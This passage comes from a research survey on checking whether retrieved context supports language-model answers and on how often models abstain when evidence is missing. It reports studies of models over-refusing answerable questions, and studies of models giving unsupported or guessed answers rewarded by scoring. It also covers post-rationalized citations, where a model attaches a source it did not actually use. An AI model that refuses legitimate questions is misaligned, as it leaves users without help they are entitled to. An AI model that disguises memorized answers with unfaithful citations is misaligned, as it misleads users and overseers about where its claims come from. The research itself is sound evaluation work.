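The small checker fell much further behind on claims that require several steps of reasoning. Its training seems to explain part of this gap. Seo and colleagues generated 25,200 examples by linking facts from different Wikipedia articles, and removed one of the articles to make some claims unsupported. Adding these examples to a small model's training data raised its score from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover and from 58.5 to 66.0 on CoverBench.

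Training data for long contexts may have a similar gap. *LongForge* (2026) examined seven such datasets and found that the amount of evidence needed barely grows as the documents get longer. A model can therefore train on very long documents without learning to gather evidence from many places.

### Deciding what a reader may assume

Researchers have never agreed on how much world knowledge an entailment test should allow, so a verifier and a human judge can disagree without either misreading the text. Seo and colleagues estimated how common such cases are. They took 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks and found 344 whose labels strong language models disputed with apparently sound reasoning. People then read those 344 claims and judged 159 of them ambiguous, which is 9.1% of the whole sample.

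About a fifth of the ambiguous claims depended on background knowledge. In one, the question was whether "Red Devils" and "United" refer to the same football club. A football fan knows that both are names for Manchester United, but this is not in the document, so someone else could reasonably reject the claim.

A fifth of 159 is about 32 claims, or less than 2% of the sample, which suggests that background knowledge causes fewer disputes than the debate over definitions might imply. But the researchers had already used a language model to discard statements that were unclear on their own, which removed over 40% of the original material, so ambiguity of all kinds is probably more common in ordinary text.

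Designers can settle many disputes by writing down a rule. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests whether quotations from clinical guidelines support the claims that cite them, and it instructs its judging model to use no outside knowledge. The judge may read the question to see which patient the claim is about, but must never treat the question as evidence.

Applying this rule takes judgement. If a doctor asks about a patient with a certain lab result, the guideline does not need to confirm that the patient has that result, because the doctor already supplied that fact. If someone asks who plays the bad guy in *The Good Place*, the context must show that the character is bad. The verifier must therefore distinguish facts that the asker supplies from conditions that the answer has to meet. The rule would also reject a claim about water, if applied strictly, when the document mentions only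 H₂O.

### Labels from faulty datasets

Chen and colleagues labelled a training pair "entailed" whenever the answer was correct, so some of their verifier's training labels contained the fault it was meant to detect. Verifiers have depended less on such labels since 2021, because developers have found other sources. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to generate realistic factual errors for training its checkers. The best checker, with 770 million parameters, matched GPT-4's accuracy at a 400th of the cost. The labels in LLM-AggreFact come from people who compared claims with documents.

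Human labels contain errors too. Seo and colleagues judged 117 of their 1,749 labels (6.7%) to be wrong. After they corrected these and removed the ambiguous claims, o1's macro F1 without worked examples rose from 72.7 to 85.4, while MiniCheck 7B fell from second to fifth place among nine models. Many of o1's apparent errors were therefore due to problems with the benchmark.

However, the correction procedure favoured the models. People read only the claims where at least one of four language models disagreed with the label, so they could not find errors that all four models shared with the original annotators. The ranking excluded these four models, but other strong models probably make similar mistakes.

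In Seo and colleagues' sample of news summaries, the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after the review. In Hobbs and Hinson's results, GauntletScore has its largest lead over other checkers on the same collection of summaries, where the test set has only 57 unsupported claims. If many of those labels are wrong, part of the lead may come from rejecting claims that the articles do support.

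### Showing that an answer is missing

One passage can be enough to show that a context supports an answer. To show that the context does not support it, a verifier must rule out every passage and every combination of passages that might together support it.

It is also easy to mistake a lack of information about an event for evidence that it did not happen. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues give the example of a question about how much money a company called Green Fields raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covers 2018 but does not mention fundraising. The model answered that the company had raised no funds that month, which the text does not support.

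People overlook supporting statements even in short texts. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on about 11,000 pairs of sentences and cited passages from a competition for RAG systems. The passages were typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, yet the human judges sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end. For example, a human judge recorded no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the cited passage gives both ages.

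Another person then judged 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the original human judge had disagreed. They agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original judge about a third of the time. Fatigue does not affect language models, so they may well be better than hurried people at finding evidence in a short passage.

Testing whether the answer depends on the evidence does not remove the need to read the context. Developers who shorten a context to save computation often ask the model the same question again and, if the answer stays the same, assume that the evidence survived. Lei and Liu (2026) show in *SELD* that this assumption is unsafe. They made two copies of each context, then deleted a sentence that the dataset marks as evidence from one copy and an equally long unmarked sentence from the other. In 63% to 78% of these pairs, depending on the model and dataset, neither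 deletion changed the answer.

Some of these contexts may still have supported the answer, because a marked sentence is not always necessary. MuSiQue allows a stricter test because it includes an unanswerable version of each context. Lei and Liu took the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original context and gave it the unanswerable version instead. The model still answered about one in five of them correctly.

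Memory explains few of the unchanged answers. In 751 cases, the deletion removed the only mention of the answer or of a name needed to reach it, but the models could answer just 87 of these questions correctly with no context. In the other cases, they presumably inferred or guessed the answer from what remained. All the models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

Lei and Liu's detector uses information that the answer itself does not reveal. Before a model writes the first token of its answer, it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. Let r be the correlation between these scores with the original context and with the shortened one. The detector computes

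SELD = 1 − r

SELD is close to 0 if the shortened context produces the same pattern of scores. Losing evidence can change the scores of thousands of unlikely tokens even when the most likely token stays the same. Among pairs where neither deletion changed the answer, SELD was higher for the evidence deletion 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A method based on the probability the model still gave its original answer scored 54%.

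This method helps detect when a shortened context has lost something, but it does not verify an answer. It requires the original context for comparison and would give a low score to two contexts that both lack the evidence.

### How much an accepted answer is worth

A verifier can be useful without being perfect, provided that an answer it accepts is much more likely to be supported. Let a be the share of supported answers that it accepts, b the share of unsupported answers that it accepts, and u the share of all answers that are unsupported. Then

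P(supported, given accepted) = a(1 − u) / [a(1 − u) + bu]

The table below uses a = 0.825 and b = 0.215 from Chen and colleagues' test on SQuAD 2.0. These rates are only for illustration, since other verifiers or data would give different ones.

| Answers that lack support | Accepted answers that have support |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 25% | 92% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 80% | 49% |

The same verifier is therefore quite reliable behind a good search engine and almost useless behind a bad one.

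The best claim checkers of 2026 have similar error rates, although on different and more varied material. Researchers rank them on LLM-AggreFact by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims they accept and the share of unsupported claims they reject. GauntletScore reached 79.5% in November 2026, about the same as the best system on the public leaderboard. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore scored 80.0% and a general-purpose frontier model used alone scored 79.6%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they released its verdicts so that others can check the score.

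These averages hide large differences between datasets. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions curated by experts, all the leading systems score about 60%, while guessing would score 50%. The documents support 80% of the ExpertQA claims in the test set, compared with 86% of those GauntletScore accepts. On RAGTruth, a collection of responses from RAG systems, about 99% of the claims GauntletScore accepts are supported. But 92% of all the RAGTruth claims are supported, so about two thirds of the claims it rejects are supported too.

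### Citations that support an answer without having produced it

Many systems now cite a source for each claim, which makes checking easier because the verifier can compare the claim with one document. Leung, Lumer and colleagues tested how well eight language models from 2025 and 2026 make this comparison in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026). They generated a report on 25 topics, with web sources, and altered about 60% of its claims by changing dates, reversing causes or swapping names. Six language models then labelled 624 pairs of claims and sources, and a person reviewed every label. The links worked for 98.4% of the pairs and the source was relevant for 79.3%, but the source supported the claim in 18.4%.

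The planted errors explain only part of the low rate of support. If 40% of the pairs had unaltered claims and only 18.4% had support, more than half of the unaltered claims also lacked support from the page they cited.

The judges rejected between 86% and nearly 100% of the altered claims, depending on the type of change. They did worse on good citations, wrongly rejecting between 18% and 47%. Their F1 scores for support, from 0.65 to 0.75, were too close to rank the models reliably.

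Judges with similar F1 scores can make opposite errors. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.67 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.65. Based on the published rates, GPT-5.4-mini wrongly rejected about 21 of the 115 supported pairs and wrongly accepted about 71 unsupported ones, while GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rejected about 54 and wrongly accepted about 12. If developers use such a judge to provide rewards in training, a lenient one trains the model to treat weak citations as acceptable, while a strict one may train it to cite less or to hedge. All these results come from a single report, and the errors people care about may be subtler than the planted ones.

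Longer searches seem to make citations less accurate. In a test of 14 models by Onweller and colleagues, cited by Leung, Lumer and colleagues, the accuracy of factual support fell by about 42% as the number of tool calls, including searches, rose from 2 to 150.

A model may not have used a source it cites, even if the source supports the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on the source. A model can answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to agree, which the paper calls post-rationalization. In the paper's experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

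Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control they considered necessary to an existing method and found a lower rate of unfaithful citation, about one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. They also compared a model with three search agents trained from it using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The agents cited unfaithfully about as often as the original model, and one did slightly worse. One would expect this if the reward depends only on the answer.

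Measuring faithfulness is difficult because a faithful citation and an unfaithful one can look identical. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers must therefore examine the model's internal computation. Someone checking only one answer can ignore the difference, because a correct citation supports the claim however the model chose it. But the difference matters for predicting the model's later answers, because a model that answers from memory and then looks for a matching passage may well do the same when no passage supports the answer.

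### Whether strong language models make verification easy

One could object that verification was hard in 2021 because the models were weak, and for clear cases this is largely right. With nine worked examples, o1, now an old model, reached a macro F1 of 88.7 on Seo and colleagues' corrected claims and 93.2 on the scientific ones. The lower scores on LLM-AggreFact probably reflect wrong and ambiguous labels as well as the checkers' errors.

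o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear claims and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. This agreement is more informative than o1's score on the ambiguous claims, which was only 9.4 without worked examples. The researchers had selected those claims partly because strong models disagreed with the labels, and then scored o1 against the same labels, so the score means little.

Partial support is harder to verify. In *GANDR* (2026), which presents a system that writes and audits legal answers, two annotators with legal training labelled 148 claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported or citing the wrong source. The automatic audit was good at flagging claims that needed attention for any reason, with an F1 of 0.837, but it often failed to identify which problem a claim had. Its exact label matched the human one only 45.8% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance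 was only 0.275.

Thakur and colleagues found a similar pattern with three levels of support. GPT-4o and the human judges assigned the same level to 56% of the pairs they judged separately, and many of the disagreements involved partial support. Agreement rose to 72% when people saw GPT-4o's label first, but the label may have influenced them. In *L-MARS* (2025), another legal system, two language models from different companies agreed fairly well about citations (0.683, corrected for chance), and most disagreements were again between neighbouring levels. This agreement does not show that the models were right, and a separate human check of L-MARS fell below the standard its developers had set in advance.

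Mohammadi's pilot study illustrates partial support with 30 cases on subjects such as visas, university admission and software. The reference material covers one, two or all three parts of each question. Many of the incomplete versions also contain a trap. For example, the material includes the fact that a migrant has paid a health surcharge but omits what the payment buys, which could lead the model to conclude that healthcare is free.

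With no instruction about how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding one instruction to answer only from the material and point out any gaps cut these rates to 0% and 6%. The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations, such as leaving out the word "most".

The number of exaggerations a test finds depends on the judge. Mohammadi scored the same answers first with Claude Haiku 4.5 and then with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. For Haiku's answers under the added instruction, the share of covered parts with an unsupported addition rose from 2% to 17%. Without the instruction, Haiku had seemed to handle 10% more of the parts correctly than Llama, but the difference disappeared with the stronger judge. Even the stronger judge agreed with Mohammadi's own labels on only 22 of 30 parts.

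RAGAS faithfulness, a standard metric that measures the share of an answer's statements that the context supports, did worse. In one comparison it marked down all 20 answers, including 5 that Mohammadi considered faultless. One reason is that it counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement, so it penalises the right response when the context is incomplete.

The study is small. One person wrote the cases, the rules and the human labels, and both judges came from the same company. But its main finding, like that of the larger studies, is that models and people can usually detect whether an answer is present, and often disagree about whether it goes slightly beyond what the context supports.

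Long contexts also make verification harder, though the effect varies. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tested models on contexts of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens that always included the necessary evidence. Accuracy generally fell as the contexts grew, but two models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at 8,000. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0% for documents under 200 words, 75.8% for documents of 400 to 799 words and 77.4% for longer ones. The mix of datasets differs between these groups, so length may not be the only cause.

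Strong models have made it much easier to catch a wrong date or a reversed cause in a short document. They have helped less with claims that a source almost supports, which a complete check also has to settle. Better models may reduce disagreement about these claims, but if people disagree because the standard for support is unsettled, they have to choose one.

### Support is not truth

All these tests treat the context as authoritative. Mohammadi's reference material describes visa and admission rules that may have changed, but a model passes if it repeats them accurately and fails if it adds a true fact from its own knowledge. A context can also support a false answer, as in the story about CERN's Room 404.

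Checking whether an answer is true is usually a larger task than checking whether the context supports it. A verifier can in principle read the whole context, but evidence about whether an answer is true could be anywhere. The verifier would also have to decide which sources to trust when they conflict. GauntletScore normally searches the web and weights some sources more heavily than others. Hobbs and Hinson switched these functions off for LLM-AggreFact, so GauntletScore's 79.5% there does not measure how well it can tell whether a claim is true.

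It is occasionally easier to check whether an answer is true than whether its source supports it. Anyone can confirm a sum without knowing where the writer found it, and most people can reject an obviously false date without consulting the source. A visa applicant, though, needs to know both that the answer follows from the official guidance and that the guidance is still in force.

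## Whether language models now decline when context is insufficient

Most of the extractive models of the 2010s could not decline to answer. A language model can always write that the context does not contain the answer, and developers train it on far more than question answering datasets. Tests on models from 2024 and 2025 show that they still give answers the context does not support, but the measured rate varies widely between tests.

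### Abstention with and without retrieved text

Joren and colleagues gave several models from 2024 questions from FreshQA, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, with and without retrieved text. A language model judged whether each response was correct, an abstention or a hallucination, meaning a wrong answer. Retrieved text made the models more accurate overall but less likely to abstain. Abstentions fell from 84.1% to 52% of questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

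A drop in abstention when context is added is desirable if the context supplies the answer. Gemini's 100% abstention rate without context appears to come from FreshQA, which asks about changing facts, so declining every question was sensible. The automatic rater judged 77.4% of the FreshQA contexts sufficient, so a model that abstained only when the context was insufficient would abstain on 22.6% of the questions. Gemini's 18.6% rate with context is not far below that, if it also comes from FreshQA.

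Claude's 52% is harder to interpret because it does not fit the paper's other results. Those results imply that Claude answered between 51% and 64% of the questions in each dataset correctly, which leaves at most 49% for abstentions.

A model's abstention rate when the context is insufficient is more informative than its overall abstention rate. The best data on this come from the 115 pairs of questions and contexts that human experts labelled. The context was insufficient in 52 pairs and sufficient in 63.

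| Model | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 3.2% | 25.4% |

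All five models abstained far more often on questions with insufficient context, but they still answered 27% to 50% of them. For every model except GPT-4o, most of those answers were wrong. With only 52 questions, each rate could be off by up to 14 percentage points.

### Correct answers from insufficient contexts

On the three larger datasets, where the automatic rater supplied the labels, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Joren and colleagues found several reasons, including that some questions are easy to guess, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, or which of two bands has more members. In other cases the model gets part of the answer from the context and the rest from memory. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television comedy,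 and the context names the film's actresses but not their television roles.

GPT-4o answered 48.0% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without any retrieved text. Joren and colleagues think memory explains most of the correct answers that models give when the context is insufficient, although some remained after they excluded questions the models could answer without retrieved text.

Rater errors probably explain some of the rest, since the rater may have labelled many sufficient contexts in MuSiQue as insufficient. On the pairs that people labelled, the models correctly answered only 8% to 23% of the questions with insufficient context. But those questions came from other datasets, and the team deliberately made them difficult, so rater error may not explain the whole difference. Correct answers are also common when researchers remove evidence, as Tao and colleagues did with MuSiQue.

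Ordinary scoring rewards answers that the context does not support. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o answered about 71% of all questions correctly. If it had abstained whenever the rater judged the context insufficient, its score would have fallen to about 37%. A developer who wanted a high score on this dataset would have a strong reason not to teach the model to abstain.

### Tests with missing evidence

The largest test of abstention, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), covers many situations besides missing context. It combines 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have false premises or no known answer. Others omit a necessary detail. In one, an owner asks how much medicine to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but does not mention the dog's weight.

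AbstentionBench tested 20 models, which abstained on nearly all the questions in a set of questions nobody can answer, but on almost none in MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger Llama models did no better on average than smaller ones. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models are unreliable.

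To study missing context, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, took questions from ten datasets in the MRQA collection, including SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They had GPT-4o rewrite each context to remove the support for the reference answer while changing as little as possible. Human annotators checked the roughly 2,400 results and agreed on more than 98% of them. The rewrites added questions that the context cannot answer, a kind that the organisers of the MRQA competition had left out.

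The prompt told models to use only the context and to answer "unknown" if it lacked the information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 62.1% of the questions, GPT-4o for 59.7% and GPT-3.5 Turbo for 13.4%. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, answered 75.8% of the original questions correctly, close to the best score of 80.1%, but replied "unknown" to only 7.4% of the altered ones. This low score was partly due to wording, since it rose to 25.3% when Ming and colleagues also accepted phrases such as "no information". The same change moved the scores of Claude and GPT-4o by less than one point.

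GPT-4o's results varied greatly with the source of the questions.

| Source of the altered question | GPT-4o replied "unknown" |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2% |
| SQuAD | 74.8% |
| Natural Questions | 72.8% |
| NewsQA | 60.4% |
| TriviaQA | 46.3% |
| SearchQA | 18.0% |

The two lowest scores are for collections of quiz questions. Memory is a likely reason, since a model that has learned the answer to a trivia question may give it whatever the passage contains. This tendency can be strong, as Ming and colleagues found when they gave models passages that contradicted basic science, for instance by stating that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original science questions correctly without a passage, but when given the false passages, it chose the answers they supported only 47.5% of the time. Leftover clues may also have lowered the SearchQA score, because its contexts consist of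 search results, and the rewriting may have left more clues in them than in a single article.

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) made answerable questions unanswerable in six ways. One original question was when the East India Company took control of India, and its context gave the year 1611. The altered question mentions only "the company", and the altered context adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company. Models could answer or choose a code for their reason for refusing. The researchers started with 100 questions from Natural Questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, so difficulty with the original question could not explain a failure. They also made a second set with several documents for each question.

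The main measure, refusal accuracy, counts a refusal only if the model gives the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the first set with 73.0%, but reached only 36.1% on the second, where DeepSeek-R1 led with 47.4%. These scores understate how often the models declined. When a question asked for a different level of detail than the context offered, the models gave the right reason only 7.6% of the time on average, but they answered just 5.7% of the time. They usually declined because of missing information, which is a reasonable description of the problem.

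When a necessary fact was absent, the models answered anyway in 11.5% of cases with one passage and 56.9% of cases with several documents. Faulty test questions could explain only part of the second figure, because a human expert accepted 88.3% of a sample from that set. Several documents are more likely than one to include something that resembles an answer, and using several is closer to how a RAG system works.

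In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) invented the companies, products and people so that models could not answer from memory. They wrote 54 questions with supporting documents, then removed the documents to make the questions unanswerable. Six more cases had contradictory or cut-off evidence. On these 60 unanswerable cases in English, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained correctly on 58, GPT-5 on 56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 53. In Japanese, the test's original language, the numbers were 57, 54 and 48.

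### One model, several results

The best models of 2024 scored about 60% on one test, and the best models of 2025 scored over 90% on another. Much of the difference must come from the tests rather than from progress in the models, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 37.6% on the first test and 83.3% on the second.

Two later studies tested a compressed version of the same model on contexts that were easier to reject. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) supplied five highly ranked search results that did not contain the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) supplied three true passages on unrelated subjects.

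| Study | Context given to Llama 3.1 8B | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | The original passage with the evidence edited out | 37.6% |
| Itai and colleagues, in English | Mostly related documents about invented companies and people | 83.3% |
| Setiawan, Natural Questions and HotpotQA | Highly ranked passages without the answer | 99–100% |
| Fasolino | Passages on unrelated subjects | 100% |

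In all four studies, the model had instructions for what to do when the context lacked the answer. It did worst where the context most resembled one that answers the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2018. Models rejected questions much more easily when a program had paired them with another paragraph from the same article than when people had written them to look answerable.

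The response format may also affect how often models decline. Setiawan required every response to include a field marked either "answer" or "abstain", which makes declining an explicit option. Even without instructions on when to abstain, Llama and one of the other two models answered fewer than 4% of the questions whose evidence was missing.

### Declining too often

A model that always declined would score perfectly on questions with missing evidence, so a fair test must include answerable questions too. Itai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4, which had the best abstention score, also declined 20 of the 54 answerable questions in English. GPT-5 declined only 5 and did almost as well as Claude when the evidence was missing, so reliable abstention doesn't require declining as many answerable questions as Claude did.

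In a more extreme case, Muhamed and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-passage questions it should have refused, but refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Models that made fewer mistakes of one kind tended to make more of the other (a correlation of −0.78).

The 60% figure probably exaggerates how often GPT-4o would refuse an ordinary question. The "answerable" questions in this test had slight flaws that a careful reader could resolve, and the prompt encouraged the model to look for reasons to refuse. In one type of error, models refused financial questions because "bank" has several meanings, although the context made clear which one applied.

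A model that abstains can also withhold answers it could give from memory. Fasolino told Llama 3.1 8B to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". With unrelated passages, it gave that reply in all 147 runs. When it had no context and was allowed to use its own knowledge, its accuracy was 83.7%. With passages from an actual search, its accuracy was slightly lower, at 77.6%. For example, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team without context, but declined to answer when the search found nothing useful.

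The test had only 37 different questions, mostly about famous subjects, so it does not show that retrieval is generally harmful. The model also did what the prompt required. Its abstentions were right if answers must be supported by the context, but they would frustrate someone who only wanted to know which team Kaepernick played for.

### What an instruction can and cannot do

Telling a model to rely on the context can make a large difference, as it did in Mohammadi's pilot study. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that describing when a model should not answer made it abstain more often, without many more needless refusals.

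Setiawan tested three small models on passages that did contain the answer. Telling the models to abstain if the context was insufficient reduced the share of questions they answered from 91.7% to 79.3%. In 3,000 trials, the models withheld 378 answers that they had given without the instruction, and 45.8% of these had been correct. For every 100 questions, the instruction therefore removed about seven wrong answers and six correct ones. Setiawan also tried asking the models to reason about whether the context was sufficient before deciding whether to answer, but this mostly produced more needless abstentions.

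The same instruction was much less effective when the context was misleading. For the question of who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", for example, Setiawan replaced the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer in the passage and put the altered passage among four others without the answer. On average, the models answered 41.6% of such questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. When the evidence was missing, they answered at most 1% of questions.

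Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading context as a failure. But the altered passage supports the answer "Anne Archer", and the context is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. A model that gives this answer has followed its instructions, even though the answer is false. Telling a model to check for missing information cannot prevent false answers of this kind, because no information is missing.

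To detect false passages, Setiawan compared the models' answers with their answers from memory, and had them abstain when the two conflicted. This lowered the answer rate on misleading contexts to 13.3%, but the models also declined about half the questions they had answered correctly from good passages. Using a natural language inference (NLI) model to check whether the passages contradicted the remembered answer gave a similar answer rate, 14.0%, and lost 31% of the correct answers.

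### What training changes

Kirichenko and colleagues examined how training affects abstention by testing Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Training started from a Llama 3.1 model that had only learned to predict text. The model then learned from example responses in the first stage, from comparisons between better and worse responses in the second, and in the third from reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

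The first two stages generally improved abstention, but not on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail. On those, abstention dropped sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included few such questions. The third stage reduced abstention further, possibly because the reward favoured definite answers.

As in the early question answering datasets, the training examples seldom required the model to say that information was missing, and the reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. Training on mathematics problems and general instructions could therefore teach a language model to answer when the context is insufficient, even if it had never trained on SQuAD or TriviaQA.

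Training models to reason at greater length made them less likely to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models that write out their reasoning before answering, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects that the reasoning training had covered. In some of these tests, the researchers had deleted everything in a problem except its final question, and the models often invented the missing details. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway.

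Letting s1.1 reason longer increased its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Muhamed and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 reasoning tokens changed its refusal accuracy by less than one point. More reasoning does not always reduce abstention, but none of these experiments suggests that it reliably helps models abstain when they should.

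The most direct evidence about question answering datasets comes from an experiment by Joren and colleagues. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small language model, by training it further on 2,000 questions with contexts and reference answers. In two other versions of the training data, they replaced 20% of the answers with "I don't know". One version replaced answers at random, and the other replaced them only where the rater had judged the context insufficient. They ran the experiment separately for MuSiQue and HotpotQA.

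| Training | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: abstained | MuSiQue: wrong | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: abstained | HotpotQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Reference answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient contexts | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

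Training only on reference answers eliminated abstention on both datasets. This strongly supports Chen and colleagues' claim that such datasets encourage models to answer, a claim their own experiment had not tested directly. On MuSiQue, the trained model would also rank higher than the original by accuracy, although it gave many more wrong answers. Joren and colleagues saved the model at two points in training and kept the version with more correct answers, a choice that may have favoured guessing. They tested only one small model, and its training was unstable.

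Models trained with added "I don't know" examples abstained slightly more than the model trained only on reference answers, but much less than the original model, and they gave fewer correct answers than either. Whether the "I don't know" examples had insufficient contexts also made little difference, which suggests that the models did not learn to recognise missing evidence. If they learned only that "I don't know" is the right response about 20% of the time, they would usually still assign a higher probability to some other answer.

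Training on comparisons between better and worse responses may help models refuse slightly more accurately. Muhamed and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 2, an open model, at four sizes and found that this training raised refusal accuracy by an average of 2.8 points over training on example responses alone. The largest version still reached only 19.3%.

### Deciding which answers to release

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and decide afterwards which of its answers to show. The simplest rule, withholding every answer based on an insufficient context, would discard the many correct answers that models give in such cases. Joren and colleagues instead combined a sufficiency label from a smaller rating model with the answering model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be correct. Their formula has the same form as the one Chen and colleagues used in 2021, with sufficiency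 in place of entailment.

The combination increased Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10 points over using the model's own estimate alone, when Gemma gave only its most reliable answers. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was over 5 points when it answered about 70% of the questions. The combination did not help Gemma on MuSiQue, where only 18.4% of all answers were correct.

Developers can adjust the threshold for each application without retraining the model. But this method also measures success by correct answers, so the sufficiency label only helps predict whether an answer is correct. A memorized answer that the context does not support can still pass the threshold if the model is confident enough.

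### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models keep guessing partly because most benchmarks grade answers only as right or wrong, which rewards guessing as SQuAD's original scoring did. They proposed deducting points for wrong answers and stating in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers.

Let t be that level, between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the chance that an answer is correct is p, its expected score is

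p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering pays only if this is greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

p − pt > t − pt

p > t

If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. Unlike SQuAD 2.0's scoring, this rule does not require anyone to label questions as unanswerable, because an abstention always earns 0.

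Penalizing wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. Joren and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on MuSiQue from 28.8% to 31.4% by training it on reference answers. With t at 0.5, the original model would score 28.8 − 59.4 = −30.6 points per 100 questions, and the trained one 31.4 − 68.6 = −37.2. The original would rank higher, although always abstaining would beat both with a score of 0. In Setiawan's experiment, the instruction to abstain would raise the score slightly at the same penalty, because it removed slightly more wrong answers than correct ones.

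To benefit from the rule, a model needs accurate estimates of its own chance of being correct, which current models often lack. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models how confident they were, the models reported the highest possible confidence in over 73% of responses, although only 40% to 69% were right. A model that estimates its chance of being correct at 95% will answer even when t is 0.9. If its true chance is 60%, it will lose 3 points per question on average. Training with the penalty could discourage such overconfidence, because confident mistakes would greatly lower the model's score.

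But even a model with perfect estimates could earn full credit for unsupported answers, because the penalty only discourages answers that are likely to be wrong. A model that is 95% sure from memory that Ted Danson plays the bad guy in *The Good Place* should answer when t is 0.9, whatever the passage contains.

Evaluators could also reward support by giving the point only if the answer is correct and the context supports it, and treating every other answer as wrong. The calculation stays the same, but p becomes the chance of meeting both conditions. For the passage about the afterlife, p would be close to 0, so the model should abstain. This scoring would need a reliable label for whether the context supports each answer, which a reference answer alone cannot provide.
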